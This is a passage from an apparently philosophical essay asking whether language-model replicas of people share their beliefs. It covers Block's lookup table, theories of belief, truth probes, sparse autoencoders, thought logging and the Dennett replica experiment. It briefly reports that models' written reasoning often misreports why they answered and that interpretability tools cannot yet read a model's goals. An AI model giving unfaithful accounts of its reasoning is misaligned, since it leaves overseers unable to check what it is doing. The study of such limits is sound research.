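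They can object that our intuitions about the table are unreliable. We probably picture a clerk with a card index, which is far too small to hold the answers for even a short conversation. McDermott thinks we mistakenly ask whether the part that looks up the answers understands anything, when we should ask about the table as a whole. This gives us some reason to distrust the intuition, but a defender of Block can answer that a bigger table still only looks up its entries.

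Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that a lookup-table machine is conceivable, so good conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He proposes adding the condition that the storage the speaker needs must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Nothing in our universe could get through a long conversation by memorising every possible one, so a long conversation is excellent evidence that the speaker meets the condition. An hour of typed messages with Ruth's replica would be enough to rule out a lookup table.

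Dennett made a similar proposal in 1978 in response to an early version of Block's paper. Block answered that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the system. A dispositionalist could avoid this by limiting premise 3b to things that could exist in our universe. The premise would then include no condition on inner processes, and the table would no longer be a counterexample. But the premise would also no longer be an account of what believing consists in, only a claim that anything we could meet that has the right verbal dispositions is in fact a believer.

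### Where the table ends

The table runs out of replies after an hour, whereas Ruth can carry on talking. This probably doesn't show that it lacked her dispositions during that hour, just as a glass that somebody will melt down tomorrow is still fragile today. Block also points out that people have limits, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years, and that programmers could in principle make the table cover any fixed length of time.

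One might reply that Ruth could go on for ever if she never died, got bored or ran out of memory, while any finished table must have a last entry. Block accepts that this may be true, but he argues that to say so we have to distinguish her capacity for language from her memory and motives, and a strict behaviourist can't appeal to such inner mechanisms.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. A behaviourist would welcome this conclusion. But any such fault in Ruth's table would have to appear after the hour ends, because until then the table by definition replies as she would.

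### Who did the thinking

In Block's example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He seems to be a genius, but the grandmasters are really playing each other. Similarly, if Ruth filled in the table herself, it resembles a collection of letters that she wrote in advance to every possible correspondent. The letters express her belief about free will, and we need not suppose that the collection has a belief of its own.

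This explanation depends on where the table came from, but Block doesn't think its origin is what matters. He says an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because it would still process information in the most elementary way. Schwitzgebel can't rely on the table's origin either, since he holds that a believer's causal history generally doesn't matter.

McDermott agrees that a table filled in by people would merely pass on their thoughts, but he describes another way to produce one. Suppose a computer model of Aunt Bertha has all her mental states, except perhaps conscious experiences. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out an instruction several times so that the computer checks less often whether to repeat it. Applying changes of this kind repeatedly would eventually turn the model into a long list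 of "if" statements equivalent to the table. Each change preserves the model's replies, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it stops thinking. He therefore argues that if the model has beliefs, the table has them too.

However, removing grains from a heap one at a time eventually leaves no heap, even if we can't find the point at which it stopped being one. Storing the right reply for each conversation also seems to require doing the model's reasoning about that conversation in advance. If so, the thinking happened during the unrolling, and the table only stores the results.

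### What each theory can say about the table

A behavioural dispositionalist who wants to keep premise 3b unrestricted should accept that the table believes what Ruth believes. The dispositionalist already has to say something similar about Schwitzgebel's balsa-wood figure, and can add that having beliefs doesn't make the table conscious or clever.

A dispositionalist can't exclude the lookup table just by requiring dispositions to draw inferences, even though the table never works anything out. On her theory, inferring that determinism doesn't abolish blame is coming to believe it, which consists in acquiring certain further dispositions. The table acquires the verbal ones as soon as the conversation reaches the right entry. To deny that this is inference, she would have to say that inference requires a certain kind of process, which is Block's point.

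Requiring bodily behaviour would exclude a table that only produces text. But Block argues that a robot's senses could have limited resolution, so it could receive only finitely many sequences of sensations in a given time. A much larger table could then list the robot's movements in response to each sequence.

A phenomenal dispositionalist can say that the table presumably has no experiences, so it is at most an in-between believer. But her theory doesn't say which things have experiences, and the obvious reason to think the table has none is the way it works. She would reach the same verdict about any other replica without experiences, so this reply gives her no reason to rank a language model above the table.

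Pure interpretivists should accept that the table is a believer, because the assumption that it believes what Ruth believes predicts a vast number of its replies and is far shorter than a list of them. Dennett's condition on storage would exclude the table, but it has the drawback Block describes. An interpretivist who prefers explanations that involve fewer minds can attribute the beliefs to Ruth alone if she filled in the table, but not if the table came about by accident.

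### Why a language model is not a look-up table

Suppose a language model has a trillion (10^12) parameters. Block estimates that there are 10^15 sensible twenty-word sentences, and 10^30 ways of putting two of them together. The model can't have a separate parameter for each sentence, let alone each conversation. It may memorise some passages, but to answer new questions well it has to generalise, using the same parameters for many different inputs and applying what it learned from some of them to others.

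So we can agree with Block about the table without concluding anything similar about Ruth's replica. Block himself rejects the idea that a machine's intelligence must always belong to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

But a system without an enormous table can also fail to think. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, needed only about two hundred lines of code. It looked for key words such as "father" and had stock replies for each. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block says intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of reasoning and learning, but he admits he can't say exactly what this richness is.

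In another of his examples, which is closer to a replica, Block imagines a robot containing a computer with a complete description of your psychology. When somebody asks the robot who your favourite philosopher is, the computer works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot says it. Block suggests that the robot simulates your thinking without thinking your thoughts. This resembles the predictor hypothesis about Ruth's replica, and the replica's small size does not rule that hypothesis out. But Block's case against the robot is much more tentative than his case against the table, and Shieber reports that Block said in 2002 that it went too far.

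### Quoting Ruth and answering for her

Companies can build a simpler system like the table, such as a replica that searches Ruth's articles and letters for the passage closest to the user's question and returns it word for word. Its answers are all her own words, but when a student asks about the man whom a hypnotist told to keep his promise, it can only return her nearest remarks about promises. It also can't tell him which of her two arguments he has just misunderstood.

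The quoting replica may still do well with a casual user. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, cites Dennett's distinction between testing a machine with "friendly conversation" and with "aggressive probing". A friendly user who asks about free will gets a good paragraph on it and is satisfied. A few probing questions would show that the replica lacks many of Ruth's verbal dispositions. So a behavioural dispositionalist can deny that it shares her beliefs without asking how it works.

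A replica that composes its own answers can do better, but it can also attribute to Ruth views she doesn't hold. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) credits his student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him, with the point that replicas trade off fidelity and novelty. Fidelity means sticking closely to what the person has written, and novelty means producing new responses. A replica with perfect fidelity could only quote, which is how Dennett discussed using the replica that Schwitzgebel and others had made of him. If a replica has too much novelty, its answers become random or generic and no longer sound like anyone in particular.

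Sharma compares this to a program that recommends restaurants. We want it to suggest new places that resemble the ones we like, not just places where we already eat or places chosen at random. We might also want to adjust how adventurous its suggestions are.

Language models have a dial of this sort, called temperature. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, a temperature of T changes them to

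pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose that in a reply about free will the replica gives "compatible" a probability of 0.9 and "incompatible" 0.1. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01. If 0.9 was an accurate estimate of what Ruth would say, both changes make the match worse, and the higher temperature makes the replica contradict her more often without giving it any new ideas. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to get the novelty Sharma has in mind, which depends on what the model has learned about how Ruth thinks.

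The argument from matched dispositions requires the replica to match Ruth, not her records. A replica that only quotes her records reproduces them perfectly, but it fails to match her whenever she would say something new. A replica that composes its own answer about the hypnotist might match her. Her records don't mention him, so we can't use them to check the answer, but we can ask Ruth if she is alive.

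## Belief as an inner representation

Anyone who agrees with Block that the process behind the words matters still has to say what kind of process makes something a believer. Representationalists say that Ruth believes free will is compatible with determinism because she has an inner representation with that content and uses it as people use what they take to be true. If they are right, a replica could match all of Ruth's dispositions without sharing her beliefs, and a replica that matched her dispositions badly might still share quite a few of her beliefs.

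### The belief box

Suppose Ruth's mind contains a representation that means her train will be late. If she believes the train will be late, she packs a book. If she wants it to be late, perhaps because she hasn't finished her lecture notes, she is disappointed when it turns up on time. The representation is the same in both cases, and only its use differs. Philosophers picture this as one sentence that could go into either a belief box or a desire box. Stephen Schiffer introduced the image in 1981, and Fodor developed it.

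The way a representation is used is its functional role. In outline:

S believes that p if and only if some representation means that p and S uses it in the way characteristic of belief.

An account of desire works the same way, except that the representation is used differently. This explains why people can usually hope, doubt or want whatever they can believe. Fodor also thought that these representations have parts, as sentences do, which would explain why someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger.

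The theory also explains how Ruth can like the man who waves to her at the bus stop and distrust the new dean without realising they are the same man. She has two representations of him and has never connected them.

The image of a box suggests that a person keeps all their beliefs in one place. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reply that the image was never meant to describe storage. They think people keep beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. For example, David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a certain railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he didn't consider them together.

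### Evidence of a belief

Representationalists accept that Ruth has the dispositional profile for her belief and can accept that a perfect replica would have it too. But they reject the first premise of the argument from matched dispositions because they think her belief causes the profile, and a different cause could produce the same profile.

Two replicas might both respond exactly as Ruth would, even though one represents that the trains from her town are unreliable and the other represents only that Ruth thinks so. A dispositionalist says that their shared dispositions settle what they believe, while a representationalist says that only the first shares Ruth's belief about the trains.

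A match is still evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after we observe a match is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that match if the hypothesis is true. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| What the replica has | Probability before | Chance of a close match | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representation that the trains are unreliable, which it uses as true | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
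| A representation that Ruth thinks the trains are unreliable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Nothing about these trains, only general talk about railways | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The match almost rules out the last hypothesis. The probabilities of the other two stay in their starting ratio of two to five, however many questions anyone asks, because both hypotheses predict the same replies. We rarely have this problem with people. When Ruth's sister complains about the trains, she is very unlikely to be impersonating somebody, so her complaints are good evidence of what she believes.

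### Cards, knobs and a dollar

A dispositionalist will ask why a difference in inner representation matters if it has no observable effects. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the form of people's inner representations does have observable effects, including experimental results that a list of dispositions can't explain.

One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is a 1956 experiment in which psychologists asked some people to pile up the spades and clubs from a pack of cards, and others to pile up the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The two instructions pick out the same cards, but people given the first were much faster and made fewer mistakes. In their view, someone given the second instruction sees a spade, thinks of it as a spade, and then has to convert this into "not a diamond and not a heart" before it fits what she believes her task to be.

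Other evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time on the dull task of turning knobs, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that it had been fun. The people paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty, who had a good reason to tell a small lie. The people paid one dollar believed both that they were decent and that they had lied for almost nothing, and the easiest way to resolve the conflict was to decide that the task had been quite fun.

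When people choose between two things they ranked about equally, they tend afterwards to rank the chosen one higher and the other lower. They probably don't do this deliberately, since psychologists found that the shift was larger in patients with amnesia, who couldn't remember their first ranking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that beliefs are inner states that change one another without our noticing.

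In a further experiment, people read the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the researchers flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, people responded more readily to an 8. Flashing an 8 didn't make them respond more readily to a 3. The difference suggests that the mind applied a rule of inference to the sentence because of its form.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that a disposition to act does nothing until a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, sets it off, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. A dispositionalist might say that the cause is whatever underlies the disposition. If this is a type of brain state, they reply, nobody has found one for each belief, and if it is a mental representation, the dispositionalist has accepted their theory.

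Some of these experiments are old, and the argument depends on their results holding up. If they do, they give good reason to think that human minds contain structured representations that explain how people's beliefs change. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also need the claim that a belief *is* whatever explains these changes. A dispositionalist can accept all the psychology and deny this. The arrangement of a wine glass's molecules explains why it is fragile, but other fragile things have other arrangements, so its fragility is not the arrangement itself. Similarly, a dispositionalist can say that psychologists have discovered how people come to have the dispositions that make up belief.

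### Socrates and the hemlock

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that most beliefs have no dispositional profile. What a belief leads someone to do depends on her desires and her other beliefs. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates drank his even though he was certain it contained enough to kill him.

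Representationalists think that examples like beer in the fridge make dispositional profiles look easier to describe than they are. Most people who know there is beer in the fridge will go there if they want a drink, but only because so many people like beer. Someone who disapproves of alcohol might throw the bottles out. Believing that it is half past six in the morning may lead you to leap out of bed or pull up the duvet, and on a battlefield it would lead you to do something else. A geologist who believes that the rocks under her feet contain lithium may do nothing about it for thirty years, then a great deal once factories need lithium for batteries, although her belief has not changed.

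They can find only one disposition typical of a belief like "Napoleon died on St Helena", which is to say so if asked and if one wants to be informative. They call this the "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism. It can't apply to animals or to beliefs that aren't in words.

A dispositionalist can answer some of this. The geologist was always disposed to act if lithium became valuable, so her conditional dispositions never changed. More generally, the profile can be a rule that takes a person's other attitudes into account, like Stalnaker's definition of belief, rather than a list of typical reactions. Such a rule is short but covers endlessly many cases, including that of Socrates, who wanted to obey the law of Athens more than he wanted to live. Moore and Botterill object that this is hard to combine with treating desires as dispositions too. The objection has some force, because the dispositionalist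 then has to identify beliefs and desires together, as interpretivists do.

Whichever side is right about Socrates, a text-only replica most easily matches the quiz-game profile, as with Ruth's belief about Hannibal. For a representationalist, we learn least from a match on this profile, because many different inner states could produce the right answer to a quiz question.

### Fading names and uncounted planets

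Schwitzgebel thinks the belief box makes believing too much like owning a stamp, which you either have or don't. Suppose you had a friend at university called Konstantin. Twenty years later you can recall his name with effort. After another twenty you might only be able to pick it out from a list of four. There seems to be no moment when you stopped believing that this was his name. Schwitzgebel makes the same point with the fading memory of a passage in the *Mengzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy.

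Representationalists reply that storing a belief differs from being able to access it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe how access comes in degrees. A representation may be available to many mental processes or few, easily or with difficulty, and in many circumstances or only some. Your belief about Konstantin's name may stay stored while access to it gets worse. Moore and Botterill explain other in-between cases differently. In their example, Ben receives an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed, tells his wife, and plans another route. The next morning, half asleep, he drives to the bridge. They suggest that he has the new belief but doesn't access it at that hour, so either an old belief or mere habit takes over. A dispositionalist would describe both you and Ben as partly fitting a profile, which misses that you have trouble remembering while Ben was acting automatically.

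In making this reply, Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no clear answer to what a person really believes, even when we know which representations she has. If so, both sides agree that "believes" doesn't simply apply or fail to apply to Ben. This adds a new uncertainty about whether a replica shares someone's belief. Suppose Ruth has a stored belief that her sister resents her, which affects her only late at night, while her replica tells every user about it. Ruth and her replica have representations with the same content but very different access to them.

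Schwitzgebel's example of the eight planets raises the question of which beliefs are stored as representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could answer it. Retrieving a stored belief should take less time than working something out, so people should confirm that there are eight planets faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127. They don't claim that timing settles every case, since remembering an old password may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

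Timing, however, would be a poor test for Ruth's replica. A language model passes every token through the same series of computations, called layers, whether the question is easy or hard. It may help to look at which layer first contains the answer. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth value of a sentence combining several claims was easier to read from later layers, as if the model had to evaluate the parts first.

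Schwitzgebel's charge that his critics generalise from human architecture is strongest against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition of the belief relation. They leave it to psychologists to discover which generalisations hold of belief, and their list includes that contrary evidence is painful and that beliefs grow stronger if left alone. If these were requirements, a Martian who changed her mind calmly would not count as a believer. Almost no replica would count either, since nobody has reason to think that Ruth's replica suffers when a student disagrees with it. But a representationalist can define the relation more loosely, requiring only that the believer draws conclusions from the representation, plans with it and gives it up for good reasons.

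### What a replica would need

Representationalism with this looser role allows that a replica could have beliefs. To find out whether a replica believes that p, we would look for a representation that p that it uses as true. When Ruth's replica says that the trains are unreliable, at least three different inner states could lie behind the remark.

| Representation | How the replica uses it | What the replica then believes |
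|---|---|---|
| The trains are unreliable | As a premise whenever trains matter, in or out of the role | The trains are unreliable |
| The trains are unreliable | As a premise only while it answers as Ruth | Nothing about the trains, since this is a supposition |
| Ruth thinks that the trains are unreliable | As a premise about what Ruth would say | Something about Ruth |

A replica in the last row still counts as a believer, but Ruth presumably doesn't need a belief about her own opinions to complain about a train. A replica in the middle row is something like an actor who reasons, during the play, from the assumption that he is a prince. Finding a representation that the trains are unreliable therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the replica shares Ruth's belief.

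Where a representationalist looks for a replica's beliefs depends on whether the replica was built by prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning. If a developer pastes Ruth's letters into the prompt, the replica has access to her sentences, but that is not enough for belief, since a biographer's filing cabinet also contains them. The replica believes what the sentences express only if it also uses them as information about trains, for example when it plans a journey. The same is true of retrieval. Fine-tuning leaves no sentences to examine, so a representationalist has to search the model's parameters and the numbers it computes as it runs.

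A model that learns from text may be unable to acquire some of Ruth's beliefs. Moore and Botterill argue that people store beliefs in several formats, including maps, images and smells. Ruth could pick her friend Anna out of a crowd, but if she described Anna's face in a letter, the description would fit hundreds of women she would never mistake for Anna. A replica that learned the description wouldn't have acquired Ruth's belief about what Anna looks like. The same is true of her belief about how her kitchen smells on Sunday mornings.

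### Do language models represent the world?

A replica can't have the right representations if language models have none. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that models can meet each of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to produce legal moves without being told the rules or shown a board.

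The first condition is that an inner state carries information about what it represents. The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But a probe might compute the board from traces of the moves even if the model never used a representation of the board. The second condition is therefore that the state has the right effects. When the researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent a square, the model chose moves that suited the altered board.

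A third condition requires the system to reason with its representations in ways we would recognise as sensible. Othello-GPT generalised to unseen positions. When Li and colleagues trained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, it handled those games equally well. The fourth condition requires relations among the representations to mirror relations among the things they stand for. Wes Gurnee and Tegmark found that the numbers inside the language model Llama 2 arranged cities and landmarks much as they lie on a map, although the model had learned only from text.

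The last condition is the most difficult to apply to replicas. According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function. A frog's visual system, for example, represents flies or small dark moving things because responding to them helped its ancestors eat. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of natural selection because it keeps the settings that predict text well. They add that representing the world may help a model predict text, just as understanding physics helps a person predict the next line of a physics textbook.

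That argument works for Ruth's letters only where Ruth is right. Keeping track of the trains is one way to predict what she will write about them if they are unreliable, but a bad way if they are punctual. In that case, training on her letters will favour keeping track of Ruth. So on a teleosemantic theory, a fine-tuned replica is most likely to share her beliefs where they are true and well supported by everyone else's writing. Where she is eccentric, the states that produce her opinions in the replica may have the function of tracking her. A defender of the replica could answer that the simplest way to predict an eccentric may still be to adopt her assumptions and reason from them. That seems possible, and the teleosemantic theory allows it.

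Late trains caused Ruth's complaints, which shaped the replica. One could reply this way to the objection that the replica has never been near the trains. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection about cats by pointing out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model.

### Probing for beliefs

A system can represent the world without believing anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out the conditions a model's internal representation would have to meet to be usefully called a belief.

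They begin with the question of why we should look inside at all. Economists can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by paying for her forecast. If she announces probability x, they pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is p, she can expect

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²] = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)² dollars,

which is highest when x = p, so she does best by being honest. This works only for someone who wants the money. Nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear that it would care. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside it, which they can't do with a person.

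The simplest probes for belief work as follows. While the model reads a sentence, researchers copy out the list of numbers h that it computes at one layer. The probe then calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The researchers fit w and b to sentences that they already know to be true or false. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, w may point in the "direction" along which the model separates truths from falsehoods.

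Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes of this general kind did very well. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences contained no negations. They included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe that had learned only that "Paris" and "France" go together would be right about the first sentence and wrong about the second. Herrmann and Levinstein later recalled that when they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score 50, even though they had let the probes train on some other negated sentences.

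Collin Burns and colleagues used a rival method that didn't need sentences already known to be true or false. They looked for a direction in the model's activations that gave consistent answers, for instance one that never rated both a sentence and its negation as likely. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations. They concluded that too many things besides belief are consistent in this way. For example, if most Westerners believe a sentence, most of them probably don't believe its negation, so a probe could be detecting popular opinion.

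These failures led to the four conditions.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Without accuracy, beliefs wouldn't help to explain why the model does so well. Testing for it requires settled facts, so researchers can't use Ruth's main opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein give "humans have free will" as an example of a sentence to leave out.

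Coherence means that the representation is logically consistent and doesn't change with the wording. A model that is 90 per cent confident that the dog is to the left of the cup should be about 10 per cent confident that it isn't, and 90 per cent confident that the cup is to the right of the dog.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading the representation to work on different subjects, so that a probe fitted to statements about cities and arithmetic would also work on statements about trains. This condition would let us use a probe to find out what a replica thinks about free will. When the condition was proposed, there was already some evidence that language models do not meet it. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction that represents truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

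The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text. Researchers test this by changing the representation and watching the output, as they did with Othello-GPT. If a model meets the condition, shifting its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false should make it stop recommending umbrellas.

All four conditions come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly for convenience, and they point out that on many theories a believer needs no inner representation of truth. They add that a model might keep track of the truth in a scattered way, and so have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of them that researchers could use. So failing the uniformity test wouldn't show that a replica lacked Ruth's beliefs.

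The main risk in probing a replica for truth is that the probe will instead detect what Ruth would say. If Ruth is right about 950 of 1,000 settled claims, a probe that tracked her opinions perfectly would score 95 per cent, failing only on the fifty she gets wrong, and would look like a truth probe. Researchers would therefore have to fit the probe to facts that Ruth denies or has never considered, such as the population of a town she hasn't heard of. They could then apply it while the replica says, as Ruth does, that the trains are unreliable. If the probe showed that the model represented this as false, the replica would be much like an actor who knows that he isn't a prince. If it showed that the model represented this as true, and changing that representation changed which train the replica booked for a user, a representationalist would have good evidence that the replica shared her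 belief.

### Logging a replica's thoughts

Such a test covers one claim at a time. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a more ambitious aim, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take a full description of what a system is computing, and any relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes to propositions as they arise. The log would be endless if it included everything the system was disposed to accept, so he suggests logging only the active or most important attitudes. Two logs for Ruth's replica might look like this.

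| | A replica that shares the belief | A replica that predicts Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The trains are unreliable (0.9) | Ruth would call the trains unreliable (0.97) |
| Goal | To tell the user what the trains are like | To say what Ruth would say |
| Action | Writes "The trains are unreliable" | Writes "The trains are unreliable" |

Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If a system's concepts of killing and humans are both active, it might have the goal of killing humans or of not killing them. We also need to know which attitude it has, since a goal, a judgement and a supposition with the same content lead to very different actions. Both points apply to Ruth's replica, whose concepts of trains and unreliability would be active whichever log was correct.

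He considers four existing methods, none of which could produce such a log when he wrote in early 2025. One of them, causal tracing, finds the layers on which a particular answer depends. Kevin Meng and colleagues changed one such layer to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and the model then advised a visitor to fly there. But the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", which suggests that it had learned a habit of completing one kind of sentence. Similarly, a fine-tuned replica might answer that the trains from Ruth's town are unreliable, yet never mention them when a user asks which lines in the region to avoid.

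Probes require researchers to know the truth in advance, and they test only claims that somebody has thought of. Sparse auto-encoders are better at finding things researchers didn't expect. These programs re-describe a model's inner state as a short list of active features, chosen from a very large stock. Anthropic's researchers used one with 34 million possible features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. But the method mainly finds concepts and doesn't show how they fit together.

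Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt have made some progress on that problem. They used one probe to find names in a model's input, another to find countries, and a third to match the names with the countries. This gave them a list of propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive, though it worked only in small, artificial settings.

Beliefs would be harder to identify by probing a replica, because the proposition that Ruth thinks the trains are unreliable contains the proposition that the trains are unreliable. A probe for only the shorter proposition might find it both in a replica that believes the trains are unreliable and in one that only represents Ruth as believing it, just as a search of a biography for "the trains are unreliable" would find those words after "Ruth thought that". The probe would also have to detect the "Ruth thinks that" part,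 and then show whether the replica ever uses the shorter proposition alone.

The last method, reading a model's written reasoning, is the easiest to use. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and Chalmers says that in the best case this could serve as a thought log that the system writes itself. If a replica's reasoning included "Ruth distrusts the company's figures, so she would dismiss these," that would be some evidence that it was predicting her. But he warns that models' written reasoning often misreports why they gave an answer and leaves a great deal out. Training may also have taught the replica to produce this kind of reasoning, as it may have with anything else the replica writes. If a developer trained the replica to reason in Ruth's voice as well as to answer in it, the same replica might write "I don't trust these figures" instead, and we would be no closer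 to knowing what it believed.

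## How closely existing replicas match the people they copy

Philosophers can agree on how to test whether a replica's dispositions match a person's, even if they disagree about what a match would prove. The test is to ask both the same questions and compare their answers. Researchers have done this with a famous philosopher and several thousand members of the public.

### A replica of Daniel Dennett

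*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes a replica of Dennett, built with his permission while he was alive to be compared with it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, which was OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They wrote ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett wrote a short answer to each, and the researchers collected four answers to each from the replica. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have offended people, but they did not select answers for quality.

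Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then saw each question with all five answers and had to pick his. They were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing and the 80 per cent or more that the researchers had expected. They would score about 51 per cent if they recognised Dennett's answer 39 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51. Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, scored 48 per cent. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, had to pick out the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and scored 24 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

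These scores don't directly measure shared beliefs. The experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, partly because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the replica used their surnames. That helped the experts identify the replica but didn't show any difference of opinion. Other failures concerned opinions. When asked whether animals can suffer, the replica once answered that chimpanzees very probably can't, and that treating them humanely is like treating a stone well. The experts gave this answer 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to what Dennett might say.

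The replica wasn't reciting its training texts. Its forty answers shared only 21 strings of six or more words with them, and most of these were stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of".

On the question about free will, 11 experts chose an answer from the replica that distinguished several types of freedom, and only 8 chose Dennett's own. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist and the replica's answer was a standard compatibilist point, so the experts may have chosen wrongly because the two broadly agreed. But another of the replica's answers to the same question described *Freedom Evolves* as a book in progress, due out the following year, although Dennett had published it in 2003.

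### Whether a robot could have beliefs

The experts also did badly on a question about belief. The researchers asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and what that would take. They also asked whether there is an important difference between a chess machine, to which we ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction, and human beings, who seem to have beliefs in a more substantial sense.

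Dennett replied that today's smart machines "don't have beliefs because they aren't able to act on them". He wrote that they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts chose this answer. Eleven chose an answer in which the replica said that we could build a robot with beliefs, and that some existing robots, such as those of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT, already had beliefs and desires. Eight chose another of the replica's answers, about the inner representations of chess computers.

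The experts had good reason to choose the replica's "yes", because Dennett readily attributed beliefs to machines for most of his career and became sceptical only late in life. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time. The sceptical writings were a small part of Dennett's work, so they influenced the replica little.

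The replica therefore matched the Dennett of the 1980s on this question better than it matched Dennett at the time he answered it. This is compatible with the argument from matched dispositions, because a replica could share the beliefs someone held earlier. A replica that averages a person's views over time is harder to reconcile with the argument. Suppose a philosopher says yes to a question in the first 80 per cent of her writing, changes her mind, and says no in the rest. A replica trained on all of it might say yes 80 per cent of the time and no the rest, though she was never disposed to answer that way. The Dennett replica shows signs of this kind of mixture. In another answer about robots, it said that building one with beliefs would be very difficult and that it didn't know of anybody working on it.

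Schwitzgebel thinks a developer should be able to give recent writing more weight, but warns that relying too heavily on a small body of text risks strange or unstable results. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested instead that Dennett changed his mind by thinking further, and that a replica would have to question itself to do the same. If so, even a perfect copy of Dennett's opinions in 1985 would have lacked his disposition to reach his later views.

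Dennett's own answer left out part of his opinion. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still held that chess computers are very limited agents of a sort, whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to them. One follow-up question might have made his answer and the replica's look much less opposed.

### Replicas built from interviews and surveys

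Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built replicas of 1,052 American adults from what the adults said about themselves. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then filled in a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

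The researchers have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They pasted each person's records into the prompt, leaving out the survey questions they were about to ask, and told the model to answer as that person. They also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table gives the share of the model's survey answers that matched the person's original answers.

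| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
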